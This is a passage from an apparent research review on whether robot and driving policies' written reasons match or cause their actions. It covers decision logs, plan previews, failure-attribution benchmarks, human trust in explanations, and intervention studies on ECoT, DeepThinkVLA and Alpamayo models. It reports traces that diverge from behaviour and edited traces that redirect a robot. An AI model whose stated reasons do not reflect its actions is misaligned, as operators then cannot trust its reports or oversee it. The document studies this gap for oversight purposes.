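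The operator can't detect this from the wording. The record should therefore store the explanation as a new entry, with the name and version of the model that wrote it, and never in the field for the planner's own reasons. Requiring an entry number for each claim also helps. Ordinary software can then check that the entry exists and that names and times match, and the operator can open the camera image. These checks would catch an invented sighting of the mug, but not a false claim that a real entry caused the action.

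### Showing a plan before it runs

A plan preview lets an operator object before the robot moves. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents in general in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. They suggest displays that show how an agent has divided up its goal, and editors that let people change the plan. They add that the value of these tools depends on whether the displayed plan matches what the agent does after new results come in.

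For the multimeter, the preview might show that the robot will look at table 2, fetch the multimeter, return, and put it down. The user approves this while the table is clear, and then the colleague leaves the mug. If the robot sticks to the plan, it carries out an approved action in a situation the user never considered. If it looks again and chooses another spot, it acts more sensibly, but the user hasn't approved the new plan.

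The problem is worse for a planner that chooses one skill at a time, because its preview is only a forecast of its later choices. A policy computed in advance can include the alternatives, but there may be too many to display. If the harvesting robot inspects five bunches of grapes and each can be ripe, unripe or unknown, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences of results, and a preview with a single line of steps shows only one of them.

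A more useful preview would show the next few steps with the conditions they depend on, such as "put the multimeter on table 2 if the camera has just confirmed that the table is clear". The robot would ask again only if a condition failed. This compromise limits the number of requests, because frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading. Syed and colleagues list this "approval fatigue" among the main challenges for agents that need human approval.

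### Finding the failing step in software-agent logs

Most benchmarks for tracing a failure through a log use software agents, which do tasks such as searching the web and writing code. Their results may not carry over to robots, whose logs also contain images and force readings.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as a task in which a model reads a transcript of $n$ steps and must find $e$, the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the probability that the predicted step $\hat{e}$ is correct, $P(\hat{e}=e)$. Agent accuracy requires the model to identify only the agent that made the error, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

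The best-known benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). An August overview, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), calls even frontier models' step accuracy on it "miserable". According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), guessing from a step's position in the log, without reading it, would be right about 16% of the time on automatically generated runs and 12% on hand-crafted ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, wasn't reliably better than this kind of guessing when it read the whole log at once, even though it also received the correct answer to the task.

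When the same model went through the log one step at a time, it scored 4.0% and 3.5%, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% in the original publication. The software counted a step as faulty only if the model's reply began with a fixed phrase, but the model often replied in another format. These low scores are therefore weak evidence about the method, and we can infer little from such a small model about the best models of late 2026.

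Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs contained the same crash. In each, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, and the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. An investigator who looks only for the agent at fault would miss the crash. A robot's log could mislead in the same way if the network failed and the control software filled in a default command.

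Newer benchmarks try to make the cause of each failure certain. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This supports a causal label much better than a person's later judgment does, but inserted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each of three benchmarks, including this one, a simple predictor could match or beat GPT-4.1 without checking whether the steps were consistent with one another. A high score may therefore reflect an ability to spot odd-looking text.

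Even careful readers can disagree about which step failed. In the blind placement, one person might blame the call to put the multimeter down, and another might blame the failure to look at the table, which isn't a step in the log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this by having models rank the steps and giving them some credit for steps that only some annotators blame.

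Models may judge the cause of a failure better if software first checks the log against explicit conditions. The August overview describes AgentRx, in which a language model writes conditions that a correct run should meet and the system checks every step against them. Another model then uses the results to judge the cause. For a robot, one condition could be that the camera has seen a surface in the ten seconds before the arm puts something on it.

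### Do displayed reasons help people catch mistakes?

The evidence on robots is limited. In the most relevant experiment, part of the RONAR study, 24 people tried to find and explain failures in four recordings of a Stretch robot. Each person used a different interface for each recording: video alone, video with sensor graphs, selected frames, or selected frames with narration. People were faster and more accurate with the narration than with any other interface. Adding sensor graphs to video didn't improve accuracy.

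This is encouraging, but each interface had only 24 trials, all from the cup-in-sink task. Participants also knew that every recording contained a failure. Wang, Liang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice errors in the narration, or whether the narration would help them stop a robot in time.

Other robot studies suggest that people trust robots too readily. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to follow the robot whether it gave little or a lot of information about itself, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found a strong correlation ($r = 0.949$) between people's satisfaction with a robot's explanations and their trust in it. This link would be desirable only if satisfying explanations were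 also accurate.

The more informative experiments use text problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers. One model produced the answers and reasoning traces, and another wrote the arguments for and against them.

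| What participants received | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for the arguments than for the traces, which barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points, and even the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

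In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. The model that wrote the argument had no part in producing the answer, so this result matters especially for robots whose explanations come from a second model.

A fixed structure doesn't always help either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats and planted an error in some of the examples. More people preferred a format that begins with an explicit plan (26%) than ordinary step-by-step reasoning (22%). But participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time in the step-by-step format and only 57.1% of the time in the format with a plan. They also raised more false alarms with the plan (19.2% against 7.7%), although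 that gap may come from a few people. The reasoning averaged about four steps, so the study can't show how well people would check a long robot log.

Missing steps may be harder to notice than wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found low detection rates when it removed steps from a chain of reasoning, and people often kept trusting reasoning whose flaws they had missed.

Adding sources seems safer than adding more explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A robot could cite its source by showing the camera image and its timestamp next to the sentence "Table 2 is free", so the operator could see that the image was almost three minutes old.

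## Robot policies that write reasons before they act

An ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) logs nothing between the camera image and the movement, so a model that explains the log afterwards has to guess what happened in between. A reasoning VLA's trace seems to be a more direct source of reasons than that later explanation, because the same policy writes the trace and moves the robot. However, the policy had to learn what a reason looks like from some source.

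### Learning to write reasons

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a policy to write an embodied chain of thought (ECoT). They used 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Each demonstration had images, an instruction and movements, but no reasons, so the researchers used other models to add them. One model described the scene and another located the objects. A program turned the arm's motion over the next four time steps into a phrase such as "move left". The researchers then gave the instruction, the scene description and these phrases to Google's Gemini 1.0, which wrote a plan, the current subtask and a reason for each movement. Labeling more than 2.5 million time steps took seven days.

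Gemini therefore wrote every reason to fit a movement that had already happened, much as Liang and colleagues' model explained answers it already had. Nobody asked the operator why they moved the arm left, and they may have had a different reason. The trained policy writes its text before it moves, but it learned to produce the kind of text that Gemini generated to justify known movements.

The policy always fills in the same fields in the same order. The table shows a slightly shortened trace from the paper for the instruction to put a mushroom in a white cup.

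| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| TASK | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| PLAN | Reach the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put it in |
| SUBTASK | The mushroom is in the gripper, so move to the cup |
| MOVE | The cup is below the arm, so move down |
| GRIPPER | [111, 61] |
| OBJECTS | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; wooden table [13, 21, 241, 248] |

The numbers are pixel positions for the gripper and for the corners of a box around each object. This is far more structured than a `reflect` entry in the DFKI system, and software can compare one field with another. Here the MOVE field places the cup below the arm, but the coordinates seem to place it beside the gripper in the image. The user corrected the robot, saying the cup was in front of the gripper. A flat image can't confirm that because it doesn't show depth, but a simple program could have flagged the mismatch between the MOVE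 field and the coordinates.

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a short paragraph of reasoning instead of labeled fields. A large vision-language model annotated the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model, trained on those annotations, annotated the frames between them. This produced 273,465 annotated frames from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

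The annotation prompt forbids any mention of earlier success or failure, so a policy trained on such text is unlikely to write that it has just dropped something. In one of the paper's examples, the robot drops the butter, and its next trace restates that the butter needs to go into the basket. The robot then correctly picks the butter up again, but an operator who searched the traces for "dropped" might find no matches.

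The traces also give the next step more reliably than the reason for it. Yin and colleagues audited 1,000 traces from the trained policy. Nearly all mentioned a relevant object, but only 38.2% contained a phrase that explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step.

After this imitation stage, DeepThinkVLA practises in a simulator and learns from a reward:

$$\text{reward} = \alpha_s I_{\text{success}} + \alpha_f I_{\text{format}}$$

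Here $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the text is correctly formatted and 0 if it isn't, and the two $\alpha$ values are weights. No term depends on whether the text is true. The training method gives every word and movement in an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces a false sentence along with the successful grasp that followed.

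NVIDIA's driving models are trained with more attention to the text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that the training traces were labeled automatically with human help, and that they link each driving decision to its causes. NVIDIA calls this text a "Chain of Causation", but the reasons the policy states may not be the actual causes of its decisions. During reinforcement learning, another reasoning model grades the traces, and the policy also earns a reward when its text and driving agree. This should make contradictions rarer, but the policy can earn that reward either by driving as it wrote or by writing text that fits what it would have done anyway.

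The current model, Alpamayo 2 Super, also outputs "meta-actions" such as yield, lane change and stop, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Software can check these labels against the car's path more easily than it can check a paragraph of reasoning.

### How the text reaches the movement

At each moment a reasoning VLA produces a trace and an action. The probability of a particular pair is

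$$\pi_\theta(a, z \mid o) = \pi_\theta(z \mid o)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z, o)$$

The observation $o$ is everything the policy $\pi$ receives, including the camera images and the instruction. The network's weights are $\theta$, the trace is $z$, and the action $a$ is usually a short run of movements. The first term on the right is the probability of the trace given the observation, and the second is the probability of the action given both the trace and the observation.

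Because $o$ appears in the second term, the image can affect the action directly as well as through the text. The equation is a general rule of probability, so it holds even for a policy that ignores its own text. In that case the second term equals $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$.

Consider a car that finds a fallen tree in its lane, an example from Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. Suppose its policy writes "change lanes" 90% of the time and "keep lane" 10% of the time. If it uses the text, it might steer left in 95% of cases after "change lanes" and 5% after "keep lane". Overall, it steers left in

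$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

or 86% of cases. A policy that ignored its text and steered left 86% of the time would avoid the tree equally often. The two would differ clearly only after the rare "keep lane" traces. DeepThinkVLA always picks the most probable token, so with a policy like that the rare traces would never appear, and rerunning the same image would reveal nothing.

In all three designs, the image can affect the robot's actions directly, without going through the text, although the designs connect text to movement differently. ECoT generates its text and actions as one stream of about 350 tokens per time step, compared with seven for the same kind of policy without text. The action tokens come last, and the network can use the image and all the earlier text to produce them.

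DeepThinkVLA writes its reasoning trace one token at a time and then generates all the action values at once. In LIBERO, it generates 70 values, seven for each of ten time steps. Each value can depend on the images, the instruction, the trace and the other values. Yin and colleagues adopted this method because adding reasoning text to a single-stream policy had lowered its success rate on LIBERO from 85.5% to 81.3% and made it four times slower.

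Alpamayo 2 Super uses a 32-billion-parameter model to reason and a 2-billion-parameter "action expert" to produce the car's trajectory. NVIDIA says the action expert converts the first model's "internal representation" into the trajectory. A complete record of the written reasoning would therefore still lack the numbers from which the action expert computed the trajectory.

### Reading and correcting the text

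Writing reasons is useful because a person can read them, find a mistake and fix it. When Zawalski and colleagues asked their robot to pick up a screwdriver, it reached for a hammer. Its written reasoning had labeled the hammer as a screwdriver, which suggests that engineers should check object recognition before checking the arm. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could write one plan and carry out another. They report that text and movement often agree, but they don't measure how often.

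Another experiment tested whether people could correct the robot by editing its written reasoning. It used the tasks on which the policy did worst, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an unfamiliar object. Without help, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts. To correct it, an operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning trace to fit the remark, and the policy followed the new trace, unchanged, for five time steps. Success rose to 80%.

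Two policies that write no reasons, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, gained less from the same kind of help, even though ChatGPT added the operator's remarks to their instructions. This is good evidence that new text can redirect the ECoT policy, but weaker evidence that the policy's own text explains its movements when nobody interferes. The operator also gave the ECoT policy information it lacked, so its gain reflects both that information and the policy's ability to use it.

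A record of such a correction should store the operator's remark, the original trace and ChatGPT's version separately. If ChatGPT's version doesn't match what the operator meant, the robot could follow it perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

Writing reasons can also improve performance. In 314 trials per policy on a real robot arm, ECoT's success rate was about 28 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO trials, compared with 93.8% for a version that never learned to write text.

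A robot can also announce what it will do without giving a reason. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to output both a movement and a description of it, such as moving a green circle towards the center of a board. They report that producing the two together often improved both. The evidence is weak, because they compared the movements with recorded ones instead of running the policy on tasks, and the match was poor. The best version scored 0.16 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

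Wulff and colleagues also found that movements were slightly more accurate when the policy generated them before the announcement. In that order, the announcement cannot cause the movement, although the robot could still speak before its motors start. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that the announcement is not guaranteed to match the movement, whichever the policy generates first.

### Agreement between plan and outcome

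Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which improves the action. The gains in success rates are evidence only that the reasoning is functional. Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness, but these don't all measure the same thing.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare a robot policy's written plan with what the robot then does. The policy writes out the whole plan, what it has done so far and what it needs to do now. In one example, it correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. On tasks like those it was trained on, the text was right every time, and most failures came from the movement.

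Their measure is the average score

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H}, z)\right]$$

where $o_{t:t+H}$ is what the robot observes from the start of the movement, at time $t$, to its end, $H$ steps later. The function $R_{\text{align}}$ scores whether those observations satisfy the goal written in $z$. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, covers random variation in the policy and in the world. If the car writes that it will move into the left lane and ends up there, the score is high.

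Wu and colleagues use "embodied CoT faithfulness" to mean how well the outcome of a robot's actions matches the text it wrote beforehand. A policy can score well without using its text. For example, a car that writes that it will move into the left lane could get there by steering from the image alone. A car that did follow its text could skid on ice and score badly. The measure is most useful for catching a robot that isn't doing what it wrote, and Wu and colleagues use it to choose between possible movements before the robot acts.

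### The trace as a cause of the action

Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition requires the trace to be a *causal mediator*, meaning that the observation affects the action only by way of the text. They divide the trace into parts $z_1$ to $z_K$. In their driving model there are three: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. For the fallen tree, these might read:

- $z_1$: "A tree blocks our lane. The left lane is clear."
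- $z_2$: "We need to go around the tree."
- $z_3$: "Change lanes to the left."

The policy meets the definition if, for every part $k$,

$$p(a \mid o, z_{<k}, \text{do}(z_k = z_k')) = \sum_{z_{k+1:K}} p(z_{k+1:K} \mid z_k')\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

The "do" means an experimenter overwrites part $k$ with new text, $z_k'$. The earlier parts, $z_{<k}$, stay as they were, and the policy writes the later parts, $z_{k+1:K}$, from the new text. The right-hand side averages over the ways it might write them. The action there depends only on the final part, $z_K$, and not on the observation $o$.

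Suppose an experimenter overwrites the decision with "keep lane" in a simulator. If the text is a mediator, the car should drive straight towards the tree. If it still steers left, the image is affecting the steering without going through the text.

If the car stops changing lanes when the tree is removed from the image, the tree affected its action. This doesn't show that the written reason did, because a policy that ignored its own text would respond in the same way. The only way to tell is to change the text while keeping the image fixed.

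Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a useful car. The words "keep lane" don't give the curve of the road, so a policy that had only those words couldn't stay in its lane. It would be more practical to require that the text determine the maneuver while the image supplies the details. The researcher would then have to decide which changes in the path count as a different maneuver.

### Checking a trace for consistency

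Testing for mediation means repeatedly editing the text and rerunning the policy, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical to build into training directly. They therefore use a weaker property, *trace consistency*, which consists of five yes-or-no checks that anyone can make from the recorded image, text and path.

| Pair | What it takes to pass in the fallen-tree example |
|---|---|
| Observation and description, $(o, z_1)$ | The tree is in the lane and the left lane is clear |
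| Description and justification, $(z_1, z_2)$ | A blocked lane is a reason to go around |
| Justification and decision, $(z_2, z_3)$ | Changing lanes is a way to go around |
| Decision and action, $(z_3, a)$ | The planned path enters the left lane |
| Justification and action, $(z_2, a)$ | The planned path goes around the tree |

The last check is useful because a path could match the decision without carrying out the justification, for example by entering the left lane too late and clipping the branches.

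If $C$ is the set of five pairs, and $R(u,v)$ is 1 when a pair $(u,v)$ is consistent and 0 when it isn't, trace consistency is the product

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v) \in C} R(u,v)$$

If any check fails, the product is zero. If each check passed 90% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of traces would pass all five. In practice, a model has to judge each pair, and Foutter and colleagues trained one called Pinocchio to do this.

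They argue that a trace must be consistent to be a causal mediator. If each part produces the next, the decision should follow from the justification, and the path should follow from the decision. If a car writes "change lanes to the left" but plans a path straight ahead, the decision can't have produced the path.

This argument assumes that each step also makes sense given the one before, which isn't always true. The robot that mistook a hammer for a screwdriver fails the first check because its description doesn't match the image. But that description may be why it reached for the hammer. A false trace can therefore still be faithful, and an investigator who threw out every inconsistent trace could lose the best explanation of a failure.

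Consistency is not sufficient either, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a car's network uses the camera image to write the trace and, separately, to steer. Whenever a tree blocks the lane, the car writes a sensible trace and changes lanes to the left, passing all five checks. But if an experimenter changes the decision in the trace to "keep lane", the car still steers left. The text and the path normally match because both are responses to the same tree, so even many consistent recordings would not show that the text had no effect.

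### Saving time by reusing text

Writing reasons is slow. On a single high-end graphics card, ECoT took about five seconds to produce each step of a LIBERO task. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast ECoT* that much of this time goes into rewriting the same text. On average, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one time step to the next.

Fast ECoT generates all the parts of the reasoning trace at once, along with the action. Each part is based on the previous time step's text for the parts that come before it, so it doesn't have to wait for new text. An asynchronous version sends the action to the robot as soon as it is ready and updates the reasoning text in the background.

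| Version | Time per step, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per step, real arm | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 5.0 s | 70.3% | 5.6 s | 64.0% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.2 s | 80.0% | 2.5 s | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.7 s | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% |

Neither version did noticeably worse than the original overall, so success rates alone give no reason to keep the slower one. Duan and colleagues also measured how much the action depended on the text. They stopped the policy after the first $i$ parts of its trace, forced it to act, and compared the result with the action it produced after the full trace:

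$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

Here $A_i$ is the forced action, $A$ is the final one, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between their values. Suppose the car, forced to act before writing anything, would drive 10 meters ahead and stay in its lane. After the full trace, it drives 8 meters ahead and 3 meters to the left. The score is then $|10-8| + |0-3| = 5$. A score of zero would mean the rest of the text did not change the action. Duan and colleagues call this score action faithfulness and treat higher scores as better.

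Fast ECoT scored about the same as ECoT for most parts of the trace and slightly lower for the list of visible objects. The asynchronous version, which is the fastest, generally scored lower, probably because of the longer delay between text and action. Its movements are therefore less closely tied to the reasons it writes.

All the versions had notably low scores when the policy wrote no text, meaning that the action it produced without reasons was already fairly close to the final one. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without text. High scores also need careful interpretation, because an unfinished trace might simply confuse a policy trained only on complete ones. The measure shows whether later text changed the action, but not whether the action changed in the way the text described.

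The asynchronous version also complicates the decision record, because a log that stores the latest text beside each movement will pair some movements with reasons the policy wrote for an earlier image. Each part of the trace needs its own timestamp, as each fact in a state snapshot does.

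## Do the written reasons drive the movement?

In 2026, several groups ran intervention tests on the written reasons of two models with public weights: DeepThinkVLA, which moves a simulated robot arm, and Alpamayo 1.5, a predecessor of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. The results look contradictory because, for each model, at least one group found that the text clearly affected the movement and another found little or no effect.

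### Renaming the stove

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used software to replace each object's name in DeepThinkVLA's text with another from a fixed list. The other words stayed the same, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The software could change the user's instruction or the policy's reasoning trace.

The experiment used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one tabletop scene. The stove, the bowl and the wine bottle appear in every task, so the policy can't determine from the image which task the user wants. Each condition had 600 attempts.

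| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| B | Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| C | Objects renamed | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Same wrong instruction as in C | The trace the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Condition D is the most informative. Each time the policy had to plan, the researchers ran it with the correct instruction, kept the trace and discarded the movements. They then ran it again with the wrong instruction and the saved trace, so the correct instruction could affect the movements only through the trace. The success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher than in condition C (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8), and it rose on all ten tasks. If the trace had only restated what the image already showed, replacing it would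 have made no difference.

Before running condition D, the team predicted that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The actual gap was 38.0 points. Their registered hypothesis was that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the robot goes for, and they report that the prediction failed. The correct trace recovered 47.8 points, a little over half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. Without the recorded prediction, that recovery could easily be mistaken for proof that the trace controls nearly everything.

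The average also hides large differences between tasks. With the correct trace, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

Two details make the size of the recovery uncertain. Condition D both removes a wrong trace and supplies a correct one, and Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction without a trace. Their way of inserting text also duplicated the markers that open and close the trace. In a check at a single moment, reinserting the policy's own text this way changed its first movement, whose largest component was 0.092, by up to 0.024. The extra markers might therefore have changed the success rate somewhat, but they contain no object names, so they can't explain why the robot went back to the right object.

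In condition B, wrong names in the trace lowered success by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct. Trinh and colleagues replayed five of these attempts at the stove task. The robot succeeded when the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. Both times the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot acted on the cream cheese and failed. Five attempts can only suggest a pattern, but the loss may have been limited because most names on the list refer to objects missing from this scene. Because the trace can correct the robot, someone who alters it can also mislead the robot.

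### Reversing claims about the grasp

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and found almost the opposite. In one example, the policy wrote that it was holding the cream cheese when it wasn't. The researchers substituted a correct trace, in which the gripper was still approaching and the next step was to pick up the cream cheese, but the planned movements barely changed.

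They then ran the same 100 simulated attempts with eight kinds of text. Each edited plan covers ten movements, and the last column gives the share of these plans in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

| Text the policy received | Success | Different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% | 0% |
| A correct trace | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp claims reversed ("holding" to "not holding") | 87% | 26.7% |
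| Objects changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Positions changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Actions reversed ("grasp" to "release") | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically clear, although a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about 10 points. The text did influence the gripper, since changing it altered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the commands. But the meaning of the text seems to have mattered little, because reversing "grasp" and "release", deleting the trace, and supplying correct text all altered the commands about equally often.

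Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions with the robot's finger movements. About 81% of traces mentioned grasping or releasing something. During the following ten movements, the fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, they moved by no more than 2 mm. When a separate monitor steered the policy toward more accurate text, the fingers moved in the stated direction 14.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 10.4% of the time.

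The 9.0% figure probably makes the policy look worse than it is. A plan to pick up a bowl can be correct for several rounds of planning while the arm is moving, and the fingers should stay open until the arm reaches the bowl. A keyword search can also misclassify a trace, because a robot that writes "open the drawer" may need to close its fingers on the handle. The substitution test is better evidence, since it compares the same attempts with different text and doesn't depend on when the robot should grasp.

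### What the policy could learn only from the text

Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from what information the policy had besides its trace. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was always correct, so a policy that ignored its trace still had the instruction and a view of the gripper. In condition D of Trinh and colleagues' test, the trace was the only input that named the right goal. A 91% success rate with no text and a 47.8-point recovery from correct text are therefore compatible. DeepThinkVLA can take its goal from the trace, but it doesn't need to when the instruction gives the same goal.

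The kind of claim matters for the same reason. The camera on the robot's wrist can often show whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy often has direct evidence against a false sentence about the grasp, but no camera can show which object the user wants. Karnik and colleagues note that in an earlier version of Trinh and colleagues' study, the policy was sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms, the order of steps or scrambled words. The groups agree more on this point than their main results suggest.

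One conflict remains. Changing the objects in the trace cost 20.8 points in one study and nothing in the other, although the instruction was correct in both. The choice of tasks could account for part of this. In an earlier round of tests, Trinh and colleagues made the same change in all four sets of LIBERO tasks, and success fell by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 in LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 in LIBERO-Long and 3.2 in LIBERO-Object. In the last of these, every task is to put something in a basket, so the policy can get most of the job right without reading anything. If Karnik and colleagues' 100 attempts were spread evenly over the four sets, the expected loss would be

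$$\frac{19.3 + 6.2 + 4.7 + 3.2}{4} \approx 8.4 \text{ points}$$

They measured a gain of 1 point, with an interval from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, so the choice of tasks may not explain everything. Their simulator also varied the lighting and textures and added distracting objects, and they edited only the traces that contained a relevant claim. Running Trinh and colleagues' renaming software on Karnik and colleagues' attempts would show how much these differences matter.

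Other policies may rely on their text much more. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study, TRAP, in which a policy called GraspVLA received an instruction for one task and a reasoning trace for another. It completed the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task.

### Editing a driving model's reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They let each model write its reasons for a scene, edited the text while keeping everything else the same, and measured how far the planned path moved.

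Three of their edits changed the written decision. One used a language model to rewrite it, so that a car nudging left around a truck on the right would nudge right around a truck on the left. Another used a fixed template to deny it, for example by stating that there was no need to stop. The third replaced it with a decision from a different scene. Two more edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with dots.

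A path can shift slightly when any word changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

Here $d_T(s)$ is the average distance between the original path in scene $s$ and the path after edit $T$. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.8 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 meters, the effect is 0.6 meters. For comparison, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives all these effects in meters.

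| Model | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision denied | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to whether normal text was present. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 barely responded when the text was deleted but responded consistently when the decision in it was changed. This is a good reason to distrust tests that only delete the text. Without the text, the model can often reach the same decision from the images, so its path stays the same even though different text would have changed it. For the same reason, DeepThinkVLA's 91%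 success rate without text doesn't show that its text has no effect.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons and the driving are only weakly connected, partly because even the largest effect in Alpamayo 1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard. Suppose a car follows its new text perfectly and nudges half a meter to the right instead of half a meter to the left. The two paths are one meter apart at the widest point and, if the car then returns to the middle of its lane, perhaps half a meter apart on average. For Alpamayo 1.5, that would be

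$$\frac{0.5}{3.28} \approx 15\%$$

of the effect of blanking the cameras, so perfect obedience could look like a weak connection. A command to stop should move the path much further. The percentage would be easier to interpret beside an estimate of how far each edit ought to have moved the car.

The team also edited the images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models then wrote new reasons that didn't mention it, so their text does respond to the scene. The driving did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same.

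### Is the endpoint a fair test of a nudge?

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without making any edits, whether the models' planned paths matched what they wrote. They took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and looked at which side its planned path ended on.

| Model | Text and endpoint agreed | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
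| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The results for the two Alpamayo models are no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues infer that the stated direction gives almost no information about where the car will go.

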